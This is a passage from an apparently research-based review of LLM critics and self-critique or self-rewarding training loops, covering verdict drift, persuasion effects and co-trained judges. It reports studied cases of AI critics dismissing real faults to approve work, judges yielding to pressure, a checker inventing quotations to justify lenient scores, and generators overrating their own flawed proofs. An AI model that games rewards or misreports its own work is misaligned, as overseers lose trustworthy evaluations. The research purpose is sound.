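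The outside models differed greatly in strictness, which weakens the comparison. They rejected between 8.8 and 43.6 per cent of the edits, depending on the author's family, while the authors' rates stayed between 13.7 and 17.5 per cent. An author that rejected few edits would look open to correction next to an outsider that rejected many, even if authorship made it more defensive. The four models were also mid-tier, chosen because stronger models make too few mistakes on these instructions.

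The result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' findings because the tasks differ. Here, someone else had already found the fault and proposed a fix, and the model that wrote the draft only had to agree. In a self-critique loop, the model has to find the fault itself, so one that accepts nearly every good correction could still approve the same draft.

### Why tests on fixed examples flatter a critic

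Developers often test a critic on a fixed set of answers with known labels. If other models or people wrote those answers, the test measures general leniency but not leniency that depends on authorship. GPT-5, for example, caught about 98 per cent of failed tests on other developers' programs but only 62 per cent on its own.

Putting the fixed answers in the critic's own turn doesn't solve the problem. In the patch experiment, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributed conditions when another model had written the patches. A developer who saw that result would reasonably conclude the prompt format did no harm.

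The passing threshold would then be wrong as well. Suppose that ratings of working and faulty patches follow normal curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.99, a developer can choose a threshold that passes 95 per cent of working patches and 5 per cent of faulty ones. If AUROC fell to the values measured on the model's own patches, only because faulty patches received higher ratings, the same threshold would pass about 37 per cent of faulty patches in the previous-turn condition and 46 per cent in the same-turn condition. Real ratings won't follow these curves exactly, but the example shows how a drop in AUROC that looks small can allow many more false acceptances.

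On a fixed test, models can even appear harsher on their own work. Khullar and colleagues placed text that the models had not written in the models' own turns. Seven of the ten models rated it as more harmful than in the baseline condition, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points on average. A developer relying on that test might loosen the threshold for a model's own work, even though the same models tended to be too lenient on text they had actually written.

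## Does the standard move from round to round, and in which direction?

The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that a critic can become more lenient as it reads more of the loop's history. Later experiments have also found critics that become stricter and critics that hardly change. Most of these experiments gave a critic one piece of the history that a loop would produce, such as an earlier score or an objection, and checked whether its verdict changed. They did not run the loop itself.

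To count as a shift in the standard, a change between rounds has to exceed the critic's ordinary inconsistency. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts.

The answers being judged can also shift the standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges applied different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, and that writing one rubric per question made them much more consistent.

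### Shifts towards leniency

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a loop in which one Claude agent built web applications and another tested them. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran doesn't say how often this happened.

This happened within a single review, so it isn't strictly drift between rounds. The evaluator applied a lower standard in its verdict than in its list of faults, and the only text added in between was its own. An essay critic would do the same if it noted that the second paragraph has no scene, added that the essay is strong overall, and gave it an 8.

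Rajasekaran also mentions score drift across rounds in a related loop for web design, but doesn't say in which direction. Scores in that loop generally rose before levelling off, yet Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

A loop may also let the generator reply to its critic. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how readily eight models abandon an answer after a rebuttal. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then read another model's different answer and full reasoning. In one condition, this second answer came as a user's reply in the conversation. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose which was more accurate.

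On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1 per cent of the time in conversation and 43.6 per cent of the time side by side. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, switching less often in conversation (37.6 per cent) than side by side (46.1 per cent). Switching was often right, since about half of the original answers were wrong. In conversation the models gave up 45 per cent of their correct answers and 66 per cent of their wrong ones, compared with 31 and 56 per cent side by side. The conversation therefore made them more likely to switch, but no better at judging when they should.

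A confident tone persuaded the models more than an argument did. They switched answers 84.5 per cent of the time when a casual reply stated what the answer should be, but only 24.1 per cent of the time when a formally worded message gave the other answer without reasoning.

Those models were defending their own answers, whereas a critic has to defend its verdict on a draft. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested verdicts directly by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judge 100 pairs of answers. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts. A message arguing for the rejected answer changed 49 per cent of them, and the figure reached 74 per cent when the message claimed that experts disagreed. That claim reduced the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67 to 48 per cent.

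In a second version of the test, the pressure looked less useful for steering a critic. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the first verdict, so the message supported that verdict about half the time. Only 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed, and the judges chose the answer the message argued for no more often than after a neutral request. The pressure made the judges' verdicts less stable, but this result doesn't show that a generator could reliably persuade them to pass its work.

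*ReviewerToo* (2025) reports a similar weakness in AI reviewers of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Their performance fell after the authors' rebuttals, possibly because they deferred to the authors too much.

### Shifts towards strictness

If a loop stops at the first passing score, any earlier scores the critic sees are failing ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues simulated one round of such a loop in 192,000 attempted evaluations. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the researchers added a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number and an earlier score. They chose that score at random from those below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

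Ratings fell for seven of the eight models, but by very different amounts. The table shows six of the eight.

| Critic | Change in average rating | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Neither increase in acceptance is statistically distinguishable from zero. With a shift as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, a critic that passes 80 per cent of good essays on a fresh reading would pass only 58 per cent of those it had already returned once. A good essay that failed by bad luck would be about twice as likely to fail again as it would be on a fresh reading, and each extra revision could spoil it.

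The exact value of the earlier score seems to matter less than the fact that it was a failing one. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it added the attempt number and a failing score. Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. Because the attempt number and the score always appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

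Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. On the one summarisation task they tested, including a failing score still lowered the rating by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the model to analyse each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning raised ratings both with and without the failing score. With the failing score, the average rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark. A developer who saw only the 4.04 average might think the warning had removed the bias.

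In another test, GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages followed a company's rules. Showing it an earlier wrong label cut the share of errors it corrected from 21.6 to 11.3 per cent. On messages that the original system had labelled correctly, a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. The warning did help here, since accuracy with the warning was 74.4 per cent whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

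These results suggest that seeing an earlier verdict moves the critic's own verdict closer to it, which doesn't always make the critic stricter. A critic that sees an undeserved high score might therefore become more lenient. The rating experiment can't confirm this because it used only failing scores. But such an effect could help explain why Pan and colleagues found the opposite drift, since the critic in their loop could see its own earlier 8s and 9s.

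Longer accounts of how the generator did its work can also make a critic stricter. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, three open-weight models accounted for most of the rise in wrongful rejections. As the assistant's account grew more elaborate, Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points.

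The longest accounts caused no more rejections than the second-longest, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. About 60 per cent of wrongful rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this objection and reduced rejections, but the three open-weight models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. They often treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. A generator that adds "I have checked every criterion" to its essay gives such a critic more claims to question.

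By contrast, critics of computer-use agents often accepted the agents' accounts of failed runs, possibly because the critics saw little other evidence. In the restaurant experiment, the review that exposed an error was always visible.

### Critics that hardly move

Some critics' verdicts depend little on what the prompt adds. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 models judge whether users' requests were safe, then changed the definition of safety, for instance by declaring any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. In the main test, following the new definitions required changing more than 15 per cent of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 per cent on average. They did about as well with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they were mostly applying a standard learned in training.

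The judges followed the new definitions better when the task didn't mention safety. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes. Explanations of unfamiliar slang also improved their performance on prompts with recent terms.

In other tests, the judges kept more than 70 per cent of their verdicts when given an explanation of a term or event in the request. This is weaker evidence of rigidity, because the explanations never changed the correct verdict and the models had already learned many of the terms.

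The finding does not fit easily with the earlier result that looser wording flipped many of the safety verdicts given by four models. Alloula and colleagues point out that the earlier test covered few judges and only one change, from a strict definition to a lenient one. How far a critic follows new criteria may depend on whether they conflict with its training. A critic that resists new criteria might keep the same standard through a long loop, but that standard may differ from the rubric's.

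Newer models may also judge more consistently than those in most of these experiments. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that language-model judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places, whereas many earlier judges did. But the paper did not test whether knowing that an answer had been revised affects a verdict.

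### What decides the direction

Whether the standard rises or falls seems to depend on whether the history contains earlier verdicts, whose words it contains, and whether anyone argues with the critic. None of these experiments varied all three factors together, so the factors' relative strength is unknown.

Earlier failing scores make another fail more likely. The generator's words have a less predictable effect, because a critic may either doubt them or let them determine what it checks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics reviewed solutions to puzzles that require finding a rule from example grids. They endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. In 85 to 100 per cent of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had accepted the other model's framing instead of checking it. The critic's own words can also push the verdict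 either way, because it may write an objection and then either keep it or explain it away.

Debate seems to change models' opinions more than reading does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models' opinions, not their verdicts as critics. GPT-5's stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety shifted 54.7 per cent of the time after debate with another model. Its beliefs on political questions shifted 13.5 per cent of the time after it read long political texts. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

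When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, most of the shift in stated beliefs came in the early rounds. If critics behave the same way, limiting the loop to a few rounds won't prevent drift.

A new argument does not always push a critic further from its original verdict. In a sequence of three challenges, Dutta and Moharir found that 10.2 per cent of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0 per cent after an appeal to experts and 18.6 per cent after an argument based on evidence. Some judges had returned to their first verdict after the third challenge.

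A change of verdict can also be an improvement. In *Rehearse* (2026), seeing the history helped a judge predict which proposed changes to an automated research project would work. Late in the search, the judge was right 56.9 per cent of the time without any history, 70.8 per cent with the full history and 80.9 per cent with a summary of it. These figures cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders.

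*LLM-REVal* (2025) had language models review research papers, revise them and review them again for up to six rounds. Scores rose after revision, and some of the rise was deserved. A human check of 22 papers found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could fix. But the human-written papers entered the loop only if all three reviewers had scored them below 6, so their next scores would probably have risen somewhat by chance, even without revision. Some papers, mostly on limitations or risks, still had low scores after round six, so the reviewers did not simply become more lenient until everything passed.

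The table compares the settings of the main studies.

| Study | What the critic read | Movement | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Earlier drafts, scores and comments | Towards leniency for GPT-3.5 | Real loop of five rounds |
| Rajasekaran | Its own objections | Towards leniency | Real loop, no counts |
| *LLM-REVal* | Revised papers | Scores rose, cause unclear | Real loop of up to six rounds |
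| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A random failing score | Towards strictness | One imitated round |
| Kim and Khashabi | A rebuttal | Towards concession | One exchange, no loop |
| Dutta and Moharir | Arguments about its verdict | Verdicts less stable | One to three challenges, no loop |
| Chen and colleagues | An account of the work | Towards strictness in three of five models | Single judgments |
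| Alloula and colleagues | New definitions or explanations | Little | Single judgments |

The evidence from real loops mostly suggests that the standard becomes more lenient, but it comes from one controlled experiment on older models, an engineer's observations and a study that can't isolate the reviewers' standard. The clearest evidence of strictness is based on much more data, but it covers only one simulated round.

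### Critics that always find a fault

A critic can also be too strict from the first round, sometimes because its instructions require it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure whose critic must name exactly three flaws. This gives the critique a definite end, but it also forces the critic to report three flaws in a draft that has none.

The harm depends on how the generator responds. Suppose the critic sends every draft back for revision, and the generator repairs half of the bad ones and spoils a tenth of the good ones. If 50 per cent of drafts start out good, one round raises that share to 70 per cent. If 90 per cent start out good, one round lowers it to 86 per cent. Over more rounds, the share approaches r / (r + b), where r is the fraction of bad drafts repaired each round and b is the fraction of good drafts spoiled. Here that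 is 83 per cent, whatever the starting share. A critic that always finds fault can therefore make a strong generator's output worse, even if it improves a weak one's.

Asking for criticism can make a critic stricter even if the prompt doesn't require it to find a fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs. The models wrongly rejected correct programs more often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the extra rejections can't simply be the effect of objections the model had already written. Jin and Chen tested single judgments, but a critic in a loop is usually asked for more than a verdict too, because the generator needs comments to revise its work.

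Switching models can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) measured the effect of using GPT-5.4 in two systems that check AI agents' work. In one system, each pass through the test set produced about 78 fewer false acceptances and 44 more wrongful rejections. In the other, each pass produced 27 fewer false acceptances and 238 more wrongful rejections. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

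Some objections may be valid without justifying a revision. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes how an economist used Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, to check proofs. Codex objected to differences in notation and called for unnecessary generality, so a person had to decide which objections mattered. In an automatic loop, the generator might have tried to satisfy them all.

But a critic that looks too strict may be right, because the labels it is judged against can be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that the test labeled correct but a strict checking method rejected. For GPT-5-mini and stronger models, most of the rejected proofs had serious errors that the human annotators had missed. Many smaller models, however, rejected sound proofs without good reason.

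A critic can also demand the wrong changes because it hasn't seen material that the answer must respect. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) tested this in a real revision loop by hiding that material from the judge. Revised answers were worse than the originals on both instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round, and answers still got worse when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints. A fresh context protects a critic from earlier verdicts, but the context must still include every requirement for the answer.

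## What happens when the critic learns from its own judgments?

The changes described so far last only as long as the conversation that causes them. If a critic becomes more lenient after reading its own praise, starting a new conversation removes the leniency, because the model's weights haven't changed. But training the next version of the model on the critic's verdicts may pass on any leniency in them, and a new conversation would not remove it.

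A critic that learns from its own judgments is co-trained. A frozen critic's standard can't change, but the generator can learn to exploit the critic's flaws, as Gao and colleagues found.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write answers and supply the scores used to train it. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Each round then had five steps:

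1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, from 0 to 5, against a fixed rubric, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
5. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the winning answer and less likely to write the losing one.

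The updated model both writes and judges the answers in the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, which may have raised the win rate, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

The critic seemed to improve too, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. But a larger earlier rise, from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, came from the initial scoring examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings.

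Agreement on rankings also doesn't measure the critic's standard, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the order unchanged. The bonus doesn't harm this kind of training at first, because only the order of the scores decides which answer wins. It becomes a problem when many answers reach the top of the scale and tie, or when someone uses the trained critic in a loop with a fixed threshold. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

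### A critic that learned to give higher scores

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the meta-judge, to improve the critic as well as the generator. Llama-3-8B-Instruct filled all three roles. It wrote answers and scored each one up to 11 times. As meta-judge, it compared pairs of verdicts on the same answer and chose the one it judged more accurate. The best and worst verdicts became training data for the critic, just as the best and worst answers did for the generator.

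The meta-judge was biased towards verdicts that gave higher scores, and training increased that bias. At first, it chose the higher-scoring verdict 63 per cent of the time. Training on those choices led the critic to give higher scores, and because the same model was also the meta-judge, its bias grew too. By the next round, it chose the higher-scoring verdict 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers had successive versions of the critic score answers written by the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training. The rubric and the model that wrote the answers had stayed the same, so the critic's standard had fallen. A loop with a threshold of 4.5 would have sent a typical answer back for revision before training but passed it afterwards.

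Yet the generator's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent over four rounds, while a version trained without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. The critic's scores were too high, but it could still rank answers well enough to provide useful training pairs.

The average score was above 4.7 out of 5, so it could rise by less than 0.3 points, and the researchers reported that the critic had become worse at telling answers apart. They stopped training the critic on its own verdicts after the second round, but its weights still changed in the last two rounds because the generator and the critic were the same model.

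A rising pass rate during self-rewarding training doesn't always mean that the critic's standard has fallen. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the pass rate rose to 94 per cent without any gain in accuracy. The original critic, with its weights unchanged, also judged the later answers. It accepted 65 per cent of a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 89 per cent after one round, so the model's mistakes must have become more convincing. When training rewarded correct answers instead of answers the critic accepted, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

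### Rewarding confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors build up in the rewards a model generates for itself. Most of the methods it examines have no critic that applies written criteria. In a typical method, the model answers a question 16 times, and the answers that match the most common one earn a reward. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, this rewards the mistake and makes it more likely next time.

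The paper defines three measures for a group of G answers to the same question. Here rᵢ is the reward that answer i receives, rᵢ* is the reward it deserves, and r̃ᵢ is the reward it would receive if only the model that wrote it set the rewards.

Reward noise = (1/G) Σᵢ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|

Self-feedback bias = 1 − (1/G) Σᵢ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|

Symmetry bias = FN/FP − p/(1 − p)

Reward noise is the average error. Self-feedback bias measures how closely the rewards follow the model's own opinion, and it equals 1 when nothing else influences them. Symmetry bias shows which kind of error dominates, and a negative value means the model over-rewards. FN is the reward wrongly withheld from correct answers, FP is the reward wrongly given to incorrect ones, and p is the share of answers that are correct. FN and FP are averaged over the whole group.

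Suppose a critic rewards 36 of 40 right answers and 24 of 60 wrong ones. The reward noise is 0.28, because 28 of the 100 answers get the wrong reward. The ratio of false negatives to false positives (FN/FP) is 4/24, or 0.17. If the critic made errors at the same rate on right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 40/60, or 0.67. The symmetry bias is the difference between these ratios, −0.5. For pass-or-fail rewards, it is negative whenever the share of wrong answers the critic passes is larger than the share of right answers it rejects. The criterion c from signal detection theory is negative under exactly the same condition.

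Tan and colleagues then varied the three quantities separately by adding artificial errors to correct rewards while training a small Qwen model on arithmetic. More noise lowered the accuracy the model could reach, and enough of it made training collapse. With the amount of noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because a mistaken reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a withheld reward only weakens the push towards a right one. Stronger self-feedback reinforced the model's most common answer, which helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

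In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on six sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per problem and the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
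| The model's own verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Pooled answers of two models | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Training on its own verdicts cut the model's accuracy almost in half. Training on majority votes raised average accuracy but reduced the share of problems the model could solve at all, which suggests that the model learned to repeat its most common answers. Tan and colleagues' own method trains two models on different questions and rewards answers based on their pooled votes. It performed almost as well as training with correct answers, because one model's confident mistake earned less reward when the other model disagreed.

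During training with the self-generated rewards, noise grew and the errors shifted towards over-rewarding. This doesn't necessarily mean that the critic relaxed its criteria. A majority vote rewards whichever answer the model currently gives most often, so what it rewards changes as the model changes. When the model judges answers itself, over-rewarding could come from a more lenient critic or from more persuasive wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

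### A critic scored by a copy of itself

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic without using correct answers in its reward, and kept the written criteria fixed. The critic reads a conversation, an answer and a list of criteria, then writes its reasoning and a YES or NO for each criterion. A copy of the same model, the checker, reads this reasoning and scores how well the critic judged. The critic makes eight attempts at each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. After every training step, the checker receives the critic's new weights.

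Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score, S, as

S = aU + bB + ε

U is the true quality of the critic's reasoning, B is a habit of saying YES, and ε is random noise. The constants a and b are the weights of U and B in the score. If b is large, saying YES more often can raise the critic's score more than better reasoning can.

This happened when the checker also answered YES or NO. The reward was the share of the critic's verdicts that the checker marked YES, meaning correctly judged. The checker was a copy of the critic, so training that made the critic say YES more often did the same to the checker, which then gave higher rewards. In the other version, the checker gave the whole judgment a single score from 0 to 4. The table shows how each version changed between steps 10 and 100.

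| Checker's output | Share of YES verdicts from the critic | Reward (0 to 1) | Critic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 0.707 → 0.695 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

With YES or NO verdicts, the reward rose by half but accuracy did not change. The critic was becoming more permissive, and a copy of itself was rewarding it for that. Switching to a numerical score broke the direct link between the critic's permissiveness and its copy's. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this removes every shortcut, since a checker can also become too generous with numerical scores.

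In the main run, which used Qwen3.5-9B, the critic's accuracy on 100 human-checked tasks rose 12.9 points, from 60.8 to 73.7 per cent. (These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table, which start from a different level.) The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 tasks to choose which version of the critic to keep. On three outside tests that report a percentage, the gains were between 1.6 and 3.4 points. Two other models gained less on the human-checked tasks, with Gemma-4-E4B improving by 5.2 points and Qwen3.6-27B by 3.9.

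The better critic was also more useful for training a generator. Training Qwen3.6-27B on this critic's preferences raised its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 80.9 to 81.5 per cent. Using the untrained critic's preferences instead lowered accuracy to 79.0 per cent.

### Knowing when to stop

After step 130, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the human-checked tasks kept rising, but its results on the outside tests fell. Its accuracy on a fuller set of criteria for the same 100 tasks dropped from 95.3 per cent at step 130 to 89.7 per cent at step 200.

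Liu and colleagues therefore monitored the checker as well as the critic, using an index they call Pairwise Advantage Validity:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

A is the critic's accuracy on the human-checked tasks. The error e is the average distance between the checker's score and the score the critic's judgment deserved, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. For example, a judgment that gets half the criteria right deserves a 2, so if the checker gives it a 3, the error is 0.25.

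Training depends on differences between scores, so the checker's error can count twice. If the checker overrates one attempt and underrates another, the two errors add up in the difference between their scores. If the expected error in a single score is e, the expected error in a difference can be as large as 2e.

Their published accuracies and errors give these values for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Training step | Critic's accuracy, A | Checker's error, e | V |
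|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 130 | 0.737 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.759 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Selecting the most accurate critic gave step 180, which fell an average of 5.4 points short of the best results available on the outside tests. Selecting by V gave step 130, which fell 1.2 points short. For Gemma, however, both methods gave the same step, so the evidence that V is the better guide comes mainly from one training run. The peak in V is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797 and includes the value at step 200.

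Liu and colleagues read the late checker's output and found that it had become lenient. It gave 3s and 4s to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify them. They don't report how often this happened. The index can't show the direction of such a change, because e counts scores that are too high and too low in the same way. Uniformly high scores also slow down training, because the critic learns nothing from a group of eight attempts with the same score.

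The critic's reward used no human labels, but the researchers used 100 human-checked tasks to decide when to stop training. Without those tasks, they could have seen the reward rise but not when the critic's judgment began to deteriorate.

### The case against freezing the critic

Freezing a critic may stop it from becoming lenient, as a co-trained critic can, but a frozen critic can fall behind as the generator improves. Liu and colleagues compared their synchronised checker with two frozen ones. The checker acts as the critic of the model in training, which itself produces judgments.

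The table gives two figures for each trained version, one from its peak and one from the end of training. HealthBench compares verdicts on medical answers with doctors' verdicts, RubricBench tests judgments of which of two answers people prefer, and CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries.

| Checker | Human-checked tasks (%) | CheckEval | HealthBench (%) | RubricBench (%) |
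|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.8 | 0.422 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| Synchronised, 9B | 73.7 / 75.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 |
| Frozen, 9B | 62.7 / 61.3 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 76.5 / 77.8 |
| Frozen, 27B | 73.1 / 72.4 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 79.9 / 79.4 |

The synchronised checker clearly beat a frozen one of the same size on the human-checked tasks. Results on the three outside tests are too mixed to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that training the two together is indispensable. The larger frozen checker did better than the synchronised one on two of them but much worse on HealthBench. By the end of training, even the small frozen checker was well ahead of the synchronised one on CheckEval. Synchronising may be a low-compute substitute for a larger checker, provided that training stops in time.

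*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent harm from freezing the critic. Its method, ECHO, trains AI agents to complete tasks in simulated environments. The agent makes a first attempt, and an outside reward model scores it. The critic uses the attempt and its score to write eight separate diagnoses of what went wrong. The agent then tries again once for each diagnosis, and the reward model scores the new attempts.

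The agent learns from the new scores, and the critic learns from how much its diagnoses helped. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

The reward for an improvement is larger when the answer was already good. Raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. A diagnosis that makes the result worse earns a negative reward.

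The table shows how an agent built on Qwen3-4B performed on four kinds of task when trained without a critic, with a frozen critic and with a co-trained one.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Answering questions by searching | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

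Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average, and by 6.0 points for an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. On science experiments, both agents did better with no critic than with a frozen one. Li and colleagues attribute this to a change in the agents' mistakes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and found that the most common kinds of failure shifted. Advice suited to early mistakes became redundant or misleading later.

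Some of the gap may reflect missing knowledge rather than outdated advice, because the co-trained critic, unlike the one frozen at the start, had the chance to learn about each environment. On the shopping task, though, the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later, which fits Li and colleagues' account.

ECHO also doesn't show that a critic's standard should change during training. Its critic only gave advice, while the reward model scored each attempt. A critic in an ordinary self-critique loop does both jobs, but they can be separated. The part that writes comments can learn as the generator's mistakes change, while something outside the loop decides what passes. This still depends on the outside score, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reward model would mislead both the critic and the agent.

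*Reward Engine* (2026) lets the scoring system for tool-using agents improve only between periods of use. Before use, it tests the scoring system against counterexamples and accepts a repair only after checking it against accumulated past cases. It then freezes the scoring system so that the standard can't drift during use.

### Tying a learning critic to outside judgments

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a mathematical proof and predict the score an expert would give it. Experts scored a sample of proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if basically sound with small gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier's reward for each prediction was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's.

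The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The verifier then needed both an accurate score and a sound analysis to earn a full reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. That improvement is less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward.

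When the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it matches the same-turn leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured in programming.

Their solution was to reward the generator for honest self-assessment. If its output follows the required format, its reward is

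R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier scores the proof, the generator predicts that score in a self-assessment, and the same system of checks rates the self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed, a generator that gives itself full marks receives a reward of 0, while one that gives itself a 0 and explains the flaws well receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The generator therefore can't raise its reward by lowering its own standard unless the verifier also overrates the proof.

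The verifier also has to improve as the generator does. Shao and colleagues retrained it on new proofs in each round, and in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced the human labels. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked any problems they reported. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded.

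Taking the lowest confirmed score protects against a verifier that is occasionally too generous, since one lenient reading can't outweigh several valid objections. But if every reading missed an error, the procedure would label the proof correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept the error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but don't say how closely.

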